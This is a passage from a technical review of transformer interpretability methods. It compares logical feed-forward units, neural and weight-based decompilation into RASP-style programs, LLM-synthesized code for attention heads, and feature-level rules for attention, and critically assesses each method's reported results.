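Oskin describes this as parity, because differences of this size could come from chance variation between training runs. But after the second pass, the standard model leads on all three measures, and its perplexity is 17% to 20% lower. In the June experiments, a model with only the logical feed-forward layer also fell further behind on BLiMP, from 1.9 to 3.3 points. A modest performance gap that grows with training therefore seems more likely than parity, but settling the question would take several runs of each design.

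### How much of the language model is readable?

Knowing that a unit computes "A and not B" has limited use if nobody can tell what A and B represent. In the version with 25% logical units, only a quarter of the feed-forward inputs A and B were decisive and also sensitive to context. In the attention heads of the combined models, 30% to 35% of the value entries met a similar standard, while 64% to 69%, mostly in the early layers, hardly varied.

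Oskin's main example is the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". About three quarters of the score for "worst" comes from attention heads and named feed-forward units. One large contribution comes from a unit that promotes superlatives and another from a unit that promotes negations, both of which seem to fit "worst". The superlative unit computes "A and not B", where both A and B respond to determiners such as "the". Although this operation is known exactly, Oskin does not claim to understand why it produces superlatives.

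A network may also make little use of the logic it has. In the June model without memory units, Oskin found that only the first layer clearly combined two informative inputs, and this weakened during training. In the other layers, B mostly stayed near 0.5, so the units behaved like ordinary neurons with one input. When small networks of the same kind learned parity, the share of units that combined two inputs jumped from 0.6% to 47.5% just as the networks solved the task. Next-word prediction seems to reward such combinations much less. Adding the memory units helped preserve the combinations and moved some into later layers.

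This method cannot yet make the whole feed-forward layer logical. In the June experiments, a model with 50% logical units finished training with a perplexity of 21.6, compared with 19.0 for the standard model. With 75% logical units, training broke down after about 136,000 of 273,000 steps, and with 100%, it broke down after about 16,000. Oskin suspects that the gradients become too small when A and B are close to 0 or 1, the values at which A and B are easiest to read.

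Other interpretable designs have reached larger scales. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) trains models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, but they are designed to make sparse predictions that one can trace to learned prototypes, not to yield formulas or logical rules. It is unknown whether Oskin's results would hold at that size.

### Readability and generality

The Discrete Transformer gives the most complete programs of these methods, but it is less general. Each head normally copies one number, so an operation that uses many positions may need more layers as the input grows. The researchers could add new types of head, including one that averages all earlier values, but someone has to anticipate each type and write a test for it. Oskin's models can handle ordinary text because they keep many unrestricted parts, but those parts are as hard to read as before.

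Applying symbolic regression to an ordinary language model requires no special architecture, but the modules are larger. A feed-forward layer has hundreds or thousands of inputs and outputs, too many for PySR to handle directly, so Tan and colleagues first compressed the vectors and then fitted a separate formula to each remaining output. Replacing one to seven layers made the model 2% to 19% faster but worse at predicting text. In most cases, compression alone caused nearly all of this decline. The main obstacle was therefore finding a few variables that capture what the layer does, whereas the Discrete Transformer has such variables from the start.

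## Decompiling ordinary trained transformers

Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer can be converted to code because their designers restricted the networks before training, but a decompiler has to work with a network that already exists. The first decompilers for transformers avoided much of this difficulty by working only on Tracr networks.

### Learning to reverse the compiler

Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, generated about 900,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a GPT-2-style transformer to predict each program from the compiled weights. Baker then repeated the experiment with two less artificial kinds of network. One kind is compressed, as in Lindner and colleagues' experiments. In the other, all the weights are trained from random initial values to reproduce the compiled network's output at each layer.

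| Networks to decompile | Examples | Program tokens right (%) | Whole programs right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 900,000 | 73.0 | 0.4 |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4 | 0.3 |
| Trained to imitate a compiled network | 71,000 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

Accuracy falls as the networks become more realistic, but the sets of examples also shrink, so either or both could explain the drop. Token accuracy can understate how much of a program was recovered, because one missing line shifts all the later ones out of place, but almost no program was entirely correct. Many of the mistakes involved element-wise operations, since Tracr can merge several of them into one feed-forward layer.

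Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, also checked whether a predicted program behaves like the original. They trained their decompiler on about 533,000 programs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It reproduced 26% exactly, but 73% of its programs gave the same outputs as the source. In one case it wrote "absolute value" where the source replaced negative numbers with zero, which made no difference because the inputs were counts, which are never negative. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* mentions similar work by Langosco and colleagues on Tracr networks.

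Thurnherr and Riesen don't expect their decompiler to work on ordinary networks, because compiled weights look so different from trained ones. Their decompiler is also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles. A more basic problem is that training a decompiler requires many networks whose programs are known, and nobody has such a collection for ordinary networks.

### D-RASP

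Huang and colleagues calculate a program from the weights themselves, so they need no such collection. They write the program in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), which has the same kinds of operations as RASP but uses real numbers and a softmax.

Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with one entry per vocabulary symbol, and `pos` is a list with one entry per position. The entry for the current symbol or position is 1 and the rest are 0. The operations are:

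- `select` compares a query variable $q$ with a key variable $k$ through a matrix $A$. The score for positions $i$ and $j$ is $q(i)^\top A\,k(j)$. A simpler version scores the keys alone.
- `aggregate` adds up one or more sets of scores, applies a softmax over the current and earlier positions, and averages a variable with the resulting weights.
- `element_wise_op` applies any function at each position separately.
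- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to give every possible next token a score.

If $A$ is the identity matrix, the score is 1 when the query and key are equal and 0 otherwise, so the program can show the matrix as `k==q`. If the ones are one place off the diagonal, it becomes `k==q-1`. The language's library multiplies these matrices by 10,000 so that the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. A general matrix can also produce blurred or uneven attention, which C-RASP and B-RASP can't express directly. With rounded results, no `pos` variable and some restrictions on the matrices, D-RASP can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

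### One variable for each path

At the start of the network, the residual stream at position $i$ is $E\,t_i + P\,p_i$. Here $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the values of `token` and `pos`, and $E$ and $P$ are the learned embedding tables. With query and key matrices $Q$ and $K$, a first-layer head gives positions $i$ and $j$ the score

$$(E\,t_i + P\,p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E\,t_j + P\,p_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, which compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. The token-token term is $t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j$. The matrix in parentheses has a row and a column for each symbol in the vocabulary, so each entry is the score for one pair of symbols. Each term becomes one `select` line.

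The head's output separates in the same way. Averaging vectors and then multiplying by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying first, so the program can average `token` and `pos` directly and apply the value matrix later. This gives two variables that record how much of the head's attention went to each symbol and to each position. Their entries are readable however wide the network's hidden vectors are.

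A head in the second layer can read the original embeddings or anything the first layer wrote. The program therefore needs a separate variable for every path, such as "`token`, through head 1 of layer 1, then through head 3 of layer 2". A feed-forward layer isn't linear, so the program can't split its output by path and gives it a new variable instead.

Layer normalization would break this separation, so Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace its varying divisor. They prove that if this replacement does not change the network's behaviour at all, one can calculate from the weights a D-RASP program that computes the same function. The residual stream at every layer is also a linear combination of the program's variables.

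In practice the replacement is only approximate. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models could be fine-tuned to satisfy the assumption with little loss in performance.

The trouble is the length of the program. One of their networks, which finds the most frequent letter in a string, has four layers with four heads each. The formula that Huang and colleagues give for the number of lines works out as follows:

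| Stage | Variables available at the start | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| Layer 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Output | 20,000 | 20,002 |

The total is 16,201,616 lines. Each of the four heads creates a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Splitting the feed-forward layer by input, a step described below, then doubles that number. In layer 4, each head needs a `select` line for every pairing of 2,000 queries with 2,000 keys, so the four heads need 16 million lines.

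### Shortening the program

Huang and colleagues never write out the long version. They begin by pruning whole connections between components, such as the connection from one head to the queries of a later head. Every connection has a trainable mask. If the mask cuts it, the receiving component gets a constant vector in place of the real signal. The constant is the same for all inputs and positions, so it carries no information, and training chooses it to do as little damage as possible. The training minimizes

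$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original output} \,\|\, \text{pruned output}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of connections}).$$

The first term grows when the pruned network's predictions differ from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program whose predictions differ more from the original network's. The same training finds the constants for layer normalization.

Cutting one connection removes every path that runs through it, so few paths are left when the researchers start treating them separately. They then prune those paths, and then the individual `select` lines.

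They also try to replace each feed-forward layer with a sum of newly trained functions that read one variable each, $f(x, y) \approx f_1(x) + f_2(y)$. This usually works, and 88% of the feed-forward operations in the published programs have a single input. It fails when the layer's output depends on two inputs jointly. For example, one network checks whether a string of a's has even length by comparing the current position with the position of the start token.

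The last step is to look for familiar operations. For a feed-forward function, the candidates include leaving the variable unchanged and "hardening" it, which sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. For a matrix, they include `k==q`, `k==q-1` and equal attention to everything. The software tries these one at a time and keeps a replacement if the program still matches the network well enough. It simplifies the remaining matrices by pushing their entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers.

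Huang and colleagues keep the shortest program that reaches 90% match accuracy, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. Two of the published programs meet the threshold after pruning but fall below it once library operations replace the learned ones. One, for a counting task, drops from 94% to 86%, and the other, for three interleaved majority votes, from 92% to 80%.

The library replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward functions. The decompiler produces the program automatically, but to understand the other operations, a person still has to study a heatmap of the matrix or a sample of the function's inputs and outputs.

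### Copying a string of unique tokens

The program for copying is one of those that need no such study. The network has two layers with one head each. It reads a list of numbers in which none repeats, followed by a separator, and then has to write the list again. Leaving out the special rules for markers, the program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
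a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1    = project(a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9. BOS marks the beginning, SEP the separator and EOS the end. Once the network has written all three numbers, the variables are:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | BOS | 7 | 3 | 9 | SEP | 7 | 3 | 9 |
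| `a1` (previous token) | – | BOS | 7 | 3 | 9 | SEP | 7 | 3 |
| Next token predicted | | | | | 7 | 3 | 9 | EOS |

This is the induction mechanism. At position 5, for example, the 7 matches the record at position 2, so `a2` receives that position's token, 3. A special rule for SEP starts the copy with the first number, and the bias ends the copy by favouring EOS when no ordinary token scores high.

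The mechanism comes from an ordinarily trained network, but the library operations make it look cleaner than it was. Without these operations, the matrices have the same diagonals, surrounded by extra numbers. Replacing the matrices with the exact library versions raised match accuracy from 92% to 94%, so the extra numbers apparently had little effect on the network's behaviour.

The method adapts the mechanism correctly to a related task. In this task, the list may contain repeated numbers but no repeated pair of neighbours, so one matching token is no longer enough to find the right place. At training step 3,300, the network's program records the last two tokens at each position and adds two sets of scores. One set compares the current token with earlier records, and the other does the same for the previous token. The position where both tokens match gets the most attention.

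In the program from the end of the same training run, the feed-forward layer instead combines three successive tokens into one variable with an entry for every possible triple, and the second layer matches on that variable. The network's mechanism had therefore changed, while its accuracy on the longest inputs stayed almost the same (99.8% at the checkpoint and 99.7% at the end).

### Brackets nested to depth four

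In another task, the network reads a string of opening brackets, written "a", and closing brackets, written "b". The nesting never goes deeper than four. At each position the network has to indicate which symbols may come next, including EOS if the string may end there. The extracted program is:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(new_a1, op=(inp==out))
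prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The empty brackets in the first line mean that there are no scores, so attention is equal everywhere. `a1` therefore holds the share of each symbol in the string so far. From samples of the feed-forward function's inputs and outputs, Huang and colleagues infer these rules:

- "a" may follow if share(a) − share(b) < 4 × share(BOS).
- "b" may follow if share(a) > share(b).
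- The string may end if share(a) = share(b).

BOS occurs exactly once, so its share is the value of one symbol. This lets the network compare the current depth with four even though it has only averages and no counts:

| String so far | BOS | a | b | May come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, EOS |
| BOS a a b | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | a, b |
| BOS a a a a | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |
| BOS a b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | a, EOS |

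The C-RASP program for brackets needed a second layer to detect a closing bracket that came too early. This network's training and test data contain only valid strings, so one layer that computes the current totals is enough.

The program that matches the network on 99% of inputs still contains a learned feed-forward function, and the three rules are a human interpretation of that function. The rules are very plausible, but testing them would require replacing the function with the inequalities and measuring the match again.

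The networks for depths 2 and 12 use less tidy versions of this algorithm. In both, some of the attention weights for "a" and "b" are unequal, so the program has to correct for the imbalance later. The program for depth 12 has two feed-forward functions, and the second corrects some of the first one's errors. A network's program can also be longer than the task requires. Depth 2 is the simplest of these tasks, but its program has nine lines, while the program for depth 4 has four.

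### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch, with one, two or four layers, as many heads per layer, and vectors of 16, 64 or 256 numbers. Training inputs had at most about 50 tokens, while test inputs had up to 150, and the decompiled programs had to match the networks over this whole range. During training, they randomly shifted the position numbers so that every position vector was trained. For each task, they kept the network that did best on long inputs, plus some others for comparison.

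They regarded a network as length-generalizing if its accuracy was at least 90% on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The results for the best networks were:

| Type of task | Length-generalizing | Of these, decompiled | Not length-generalizing | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight algorithmic successes include sorting, counting, and copying in either direction. The three failures are copying with unlimited repeats, parity and binary addition.

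The reduction in length was often enormous. For the most frequent letter, the network whose full translation has 16,201,616 lines came down to three:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The network computes each letter's share and predicts the letter with the largest share. The program for a larger, one-layer network for the same task started with 56 lines and ended with the same three lines. Most of the larger network was unnecessary for the task, so pruning could remove it.

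The trained network outputs its answer one number at a time, so at each step it only has to find the smallest number above the one it just output. The extracted program therefore doesn't count smaller tokens, as the RASP program for sorting does. The network's attention scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the feed-forward layer then picks out the strongest candidate. The extracted program's match accuracy is 90%.

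Three of the nine programs for formal languages don't use attention, so these successes provide little evidence about it. One is for a language of strings of 1s, and the entire program is a fixed bias. Another is for a language in which the letters a to e have to appear in order, and it uses a single table listing which letters may follow each one.

To test how much the results depend on chance, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter decompiled to the same program, although pruning had left seven different sets of connections, which would have appeared as seven different circuit diagrams. Seven of the ten copying networks could be decompiled, and they gave three different programs. On the counting task, only one network in ten generalized to long inputs, and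 it was the only one that could be decompiled. The table above therefore describes the best networks, and a typical training run may do worse.

### Does a failure tell us about the network or the method?

Huang and colleagues interpret their failures to extract programs as a finding about transformers. By the length-generalization conjecture, a network that fails on long inputs probably never learned a short program, so there is none to extract. In a blog post, the same researchers say more generally that models that generalize tend to be easier to interpret. Other work supports the connection between programs and generalization, but not the claim about extraction. Yang and colleagues trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and found the same contrast between languages with and without C-RASP programs across random seeds.

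Several results favour this interpretation. Network size doesn't explain the failures, since a copying network with four layers and four heads scored 0% on the longest inputs and couldn't be decompiled, while networks just as large succeeded on other tasks. When Huang and colleagues repeated the first pruning stage with the original layer normalization, most of the networks that had failed still needed many of their connections, so the linear approximation wasn't the only obstacle.

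C-RASP can't express the flip-flop language, and Huang and colleagues couldn't decompile the network trained on it, although the network answered every length test correctly. They suspect that their tests were too easy to expose its errors.

Decompilation also failed for the language of brackets nested to depth three, but complicated paths don't explain this failure. The network has only one layer and one head, and its full translation would have just 14 lines. It made no errors at any tested length, and a network of the same size for depth two was decompiled with a perfect match. Decompiling the depth-three network failed because replacing the divisor in layer normalization changed its answers too much. The network may use the division as part of its calculation. If so, it might still follow a short algorithm, but one that this translation can't describe.

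Whether a network can be decompiled depends mostly on its layer normalization. In the main comparison on algorithmic tasks, a network could be decompiled if and only if its normalization could be made linear. The finding that only generalizing networks have short programs therefore depends heavily on the finding that only generalizing networks still work after this change.

Requiring the program to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens also makes some failures more likely, because a network that has learned only short inputs may give erratic answers on long ones, and the program must reproduce them. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and pruned them again using only inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three could then be decompiled, but for the other three, making layer normalization linear still reduced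 match accuracy to almost zero. Half of these networks therefore had a simpler description for the inputs they could handle, though it would not explain their errors on longer ones.

The parity and addition networks are weak evidence for a different reason. Neither fully learned its task. The addition network got only 50% of its sums right even at the training lengths, and the parity network scored 93.9%. So they don't show whether a network that has mastered short inputs by some other method can be decompiled.

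The repeated training runs also show that the correspondence between generalization and decompilation is imperfect. All ten networks for copying without repeated pairs generalized, but only seven were decompiled. For the interleaved majority votes, none of the ten generalized by the 90% standard, yet two were decompiled. For reverse copying, nine were decompiled and eight generalized. Across the 80 networks, generalization and decompilation disagree in at least six cases. The tendency for them to agree is strong, but failing to decompile a network doesn't prove that it has no short program.

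The successes are better evidence about mechanisms because each program comes from the network's own connections, and pruning tests whether the network works without the others. But the program and the network are still compared only on their outputs, and training adjusted the constants and replaced some of the feed-forward functions during decompilation. A more direct test of the copying program would be to overwrite a previous-token record in both the network and the program.

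### Obstacles to decompiling language models

Huang and colleagues don't claim that the method works on language models. The most obvious difficulty is size. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so by the same counting rule, without splitting the feed-forward layers, its translation would have about 50 trillion variables. Pruning in stages avoids listing them all, but the resulting program can be readable only if very few paths matter.

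Large vocabularies are also a problem. The experiments used at most about 150 ordinary symbols, few enough for a person to read a heatmap of token pairs. With a language model's 50,000 tokens, an unsimplified matrix has billions of entries, like the tables Elhage and colleagues had already found in one-layer models.

Feed-forward layers may cause more trouble in language models than they did in these small networks. If the output of one feed-forward layer passes through attention into another, and no library function replaces the first layer, the entries of the variable between them are as unreadable as those of the network's hidden vector. None of the small networks' final programs contained such a variable. Language models are likely to produce them, because they have many more feed-forward layers and use them for much more than thresholds and sharpening.

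The translation also assumes that the residual stream contains position vectors, so rotary encodings would need different treatment. If a language model has to be fine-tuned to make its layer normalization linear, the resulting program describes the fine-tuned model, whose mechanisms may differ from the original's.

Even without these technical problems, Huang and colleagues think a short program is unlikely to cover everything a language model learns from its training text, which includes grammar, facts and many different tasks. They find it more plausible that the model contains small programs for particular tasks, and they cite induction heads as an example. No one has yet tested whether their method could find and isolate such programs inside a language model.

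## Replacing attention heads in language models with synthesized code

Hayes and colleagues aim to replace the attention maps of single heads with Python functions. This is a smaller task than full decompilation, which has to account for every important path through a network. Nobody has yet done that for a language model.

### From attention maps to Python

They first recorded every head's maps while the models read TinyStories, a collection of simply written short stories. A map has an entry for every pair of positions, so they kept only the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed them as pairs of tokens in a prompt. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, to write a function that produces the map from the text alone. The function could use NumPy for arithmetic, and spaCy and NLTK for language processing.

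Functions that didn't run scored zero. For the others, the researchers compared predicted and real attention maps, showed Claude the examples with the best and worst scores, and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version did better on new text.

Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, a project page from an earlier stage of the work, give some examples of such functions. One of them links words that are grammatically related. In simplified form:

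```
def dependencies(sentence):
    out = a square table of zeros
    for word in parse(sentence):
        for child in word.children:
            out[word, child] = 1
            out[child, word] = 1
    return out, with each row divided by its sum
```

In "The dog chased a ball", the row for "chased" puts half its attention on "dog" and half on "ball". The code is short because most of the computation happens inside `parse`, which is itself a trained statistical model. `parse` also uses the whole sentence. That suits a model such as BERT, which uses context in both directions, but a head in GPT-2 has access only to the current word and the ones before it. A program for GPT-2 that parsed the full sentence could use information the head doesn't have.

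### Scoring a program on three tokens

The score is the intersection-over-union (IoU) of the real map $A$ and the predicted map $\hat A$:

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}.$$

It is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if they never put weight on the same entry. Suppose a head reads three tokens, and we compare it with two simple programs:

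| Position | Head | Program "first token" | Program "previous token" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

For "first token", the smaller entries add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5 and the larger ones to 1 + 1.1 + 1.4 = 3.5, so the score is 2.5/3.5, or 71%. For "previous token", the sums are 2.2 and 3.8, and the score is 58%. Both programs get the first row right automatically, because position 1 can read only from itself.

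Every row of both maps sums to 1, so if the two maps agree on where a share $m$ of the attention goes, the IoU is $m/(2-m)$. A score of 70% therefore means that they agree on about 82% of the attention, and a score of 40% means that they agree on about 57%.

### The library and its scores

Hayes and colleagues synthesized programs for all 1,664 attention heads of four models: BERT-base and GPT-2 small with 144 heads each, TinyLlama-1.1B with 704, and Llama-3B with 672. They kept one program per head, chosen from fewer than 4,000 candidates, for about $150 in total. They then tested each head against the whole library of programs and picked the one with the highest score, even if it was written for a different head.

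The best programs had a mean score of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, all of which generate text. These programs beat the baselines of random and uniform attention by a wide margin. The programs for BERT did too, but they fit most of its heads poorly.

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and all but one in TinyLlama (99.9%), the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. Choosing from the library raised the mean score by 0.15 in GPT-2 and by 0.39 in TinyLlama. The library therefore works more like a set of general templates, some of which fit many heads, than a set of descriptions of individual heads.

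The figures in the paper don't all agree. The abstract mentions fewer than 1,000 programs, perhaps counting only those that best fit some head. It also reports a median score "as high as 70%", which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 79% for Llama-3B. If that model's median were 70% or less, the lower half of its heads would have to average at least 58% to produce that mean, even if all the others scored 100%. Yet the paper also says that a substantial fraction of heads score below 40%. An appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's, although Llama-3B's mean is higher. The programs clearly fit many heads well, but the claim that they fit larger models better is less well supported.

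### Running the models with the programs inside

A predicted attention map might closely match the real one but still miss the part of the pattern that affects the model's output. To check this, the researchers replaced the real maps with predicted ones during the model's computation, starting with the best-fitting heads, and left everything else unchanged. This avoids the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output, because it measures how changing the weights affects the output.

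According to the abstract, replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity on average by "as low as" 16%, which sounds like a favourable case rather than a typical one. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case further examples of the simple stories the programs were written for. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, the main text reports no significant loss with up to 30–40% of the heads replaced. The two results are compatible because any small change in the model's probabilities can affect perplexity, but a multiple-choice score changes only if a different option ranks first.

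The more informative comparison is with deleting the same heads outright:

| Measure | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | programs better at every level tested | no difference up to about a quarter of heads, then programs better | programs better at every level tested |
| Benchmarks | little difference up to about half of heads | little difference up to about a third of heads | programs better |

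Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures what 30–40% of heads do. The benchmarks can't establish this for GPT-2, because deleting those heads gives nearly the same results as replacing them with programs. The perplexity results are better evidence, at least for GPT-2 and Llama-3B, because they show that the programs preserve some of what the heads do, which is lost when the heads are deleted.

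In another control, each head received a program from a different category, such as a grammatical program for a head that normally attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time the first 5–10% of heads had been replaced. The kind of program therefore matters a great deal, but a program can beat this control without being accurate, because a head that normally adds little to the residual stream does more harm if it copies the wrong words than if it does nothing.

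### Heads that mostly attend to the first token

Many of the best-fitting programs just read from the first token. They dominate the early layers of GPT-2, and the researchers suspect that the heads they replaced first in TinyLlama are mostly of this kind. Such heads are common because softmax weights must add up to one, so a head has to attend to some token even when none is useful. The first token often serves as an "attention sink" in these cases.

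*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines one such head in Gemma 7B and compares it to an if-else statement. Normally the head attends to the first token, whose value vector is small, so the head adds little to the residual stream. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head switches sharply to the apostrophe, which has a large value vector.

Leaving out the "if" part would barely lower the IoU score. Suppose the head reads 100 positions and finds an apostrophe at three of them. A program that always picks the first token agrees with the head at 97 positions and scores 97/103, or 94%. It is wrong only at the three positions where the head does something useful. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many Llama-3B heads in the first-token category occasionally carry out some other function.

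Sinks may also explain why the scores seem to rise with model size. The paper suggests a different reason, that heads in larger models are more specialized and therefore easier to describe. Barbero and colleagues argue that larger models need stronger sinks to prevent information from different tokens blending together, and they found that 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B put a substantial share of their attention on the first token. More sinks would raise the average score even if the remaining heads were no easier to describe.

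A head that attends to the first token isn't always idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many heads they could switch off on each input while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, within 1% of the original. Averaged over 14 models, the share was under 5% when they chose heads by attention to the first token and about 12% when they used other measures, most often the size of a head's output. For Llama-3.2-3B, the Llama-3B model used in the replacement experiments, both approaches gave about 8%. The 25% of heads replaced in that model therefore probably include many that matter, which gives the programs some support. The results also show a limit of the IoU score, which compares only attention weights and ignores how much a head contributes.

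Deleting sink heads confirms that benchmark accuracy is less sensitive than perplexity. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads that attend most strongly to the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, at a pruning ratio of 25%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, while perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

### Does the program need to read the text?

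Deleting the head is a fairly weak baseline for a program that replaces it, because deletion removes the head's contribution altogether. A stricter baseline is a fixed attention map that is the same for every text. If the fixed map does as well as the program, the program's rules about words and grammar contribute nothing.

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention map in BERT and two related models with its average over many texts. Replacing the maps in every head lowered performance on six language tasks by only 8% on average, and replacing them in half the heads usually made little difference. The models that originally performed best had the largest drops.

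The choice of fixed map mattered. RoBERTa-base, one of the models, scored 0.92 at recognizing names with real attention, 0.89 with averaged maps and 0.57 with the heads deleted. A map that doesn't depend on the input words can therefore do well, and much better than deletion, without an input-dependent program.

These results don't carry over directly to GPT-2 or Llama, because Hassid and colleagues used bidirectional models and trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which could partly compensate for the damage. But the results suggest that programs may do better than deletion largely because they capture a default pattern, such as "attend to the first token" or "attend to nearby words". Comparing each program with its own head's average attention map would test this.

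### What remains as numbers

Even a program that reproduces a head's attention map perfectly does not describe what the head copies or what the feed-forward layers compute. In a standard layer such as GPT-2's, the query and key matrices hold about a sixth of the weights. Programs for a quarter of the heads therefore replace only about 4% of the weights in the layers.

The programs also work from the raw text instead of from queries and keys. A head in layer 10 reads vectors that nine layers have already changed, so its program has to redo whatever those layers computed. This may be one reason so many heads score below 40%. Another may be that Claude could revise each program only once. Much stronger models are now available, and more rounds of revision would be easy to add.

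### Rules for what a head copies

Rules calculated from the weights can include the copying step. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with GPT-2 small. It starts from features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each rule specifies which features in a head's input turn on a given feature in its output.

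Let $d_q$ and $d_k$ be the directions of two input features, one at the position that reads and one at the position it reads from, and let $u$ be the direction of the output feature. Two numbers determine the rule:

$$\text{attention score} = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k, \qquad \text{value score} = d_k^\top W_V^\top u.$$

The first measures how strongly the pair attracts attention, and the second measures how much the copied information promotes the output feature. The decompiler for small transformers multiplies out the same query and key matrices, but uses tokens and positions instead of learned features.

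If the attention score and the value score are both positive, the result is a skip-gram rule, which matches one item followed at any distance by another. One first-layer feature responds to "If" followed later by "then", as in "If that's his attitude, then". For that feature, this pair has the highest attention score (0.132), and "If" has the highest value score (0.139).

Some rules describe what turns a feature off. One feature responds to "://" followed by "com", as at the end of a web address, but much less if the text contains "twitter". The word "twitter" draws attention away from "://", and its own value score is negative. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss this absence rule, because it shows up in texts where the feature is inactive. A few features also count occurrences, such as one that becomes more active the more often the word "games"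 appears.

To test the skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues used them to predict whether a feature is active in a text. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in higher layers. The test was fairly easy because it used the 100 texts that activated each feature most and 100 that didn't activate it at all, leaving out the weak activations in between. They tested the absence rules more directly by adding the distracting word to the start of a text. The feature's activation fell, and fell further with each extra copy. Their estimates of how common absence rules are range from over a quarter of the first-layer features to a majority of the features with skip-gram rules.

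A Python program produces a complete attention map that can be used inside the model, but it is based on examples and leaves out the values. The rules are derived from the weights and cover the values, but the researchers used them only to predict when features are active, not to replace a head. A hundred rules per feature is also a lot to read in a model with 144 heads and many features per head. In later layers, the rules refer to features rather than words. Someone still has to interpret those features, and tracing them back to words would require explaining the feed-forward layers in between.

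### Why a query matches a key

Work from 2026 looks more closely at the comparison that the Python programs bypass. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, ask which shared property makes a query match a key. For each query $q$, they take one key $k^+$ that shares the property and another key $k^-$ that doesn't, with everything else held constant. They then average over many examples:

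$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big].$$

Whatever the two kinds of pair have in common cancels out. The main directions of the matrix $\Delta C$ show where the head encodes the property in its queries and keys.

They first tested the method on small attention heads that had to find an item by matching two hidden properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each property, provided the head had enough room to store both without superposition. When they swapped the corresponding parts of two keys, all the attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect.

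Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models pick out the list items that belong to a requested category, and the method located the parts of the queries and keys that encode the category. Attention scores are dot products, so one can split them into a contribution from each identified property and an unexplained remainder. A program that predicts the attention map from text doesn't provide this breakdown. But Lee and colleagues have to decide in advance which property to look for, and the network may not divide up the information the way they do.

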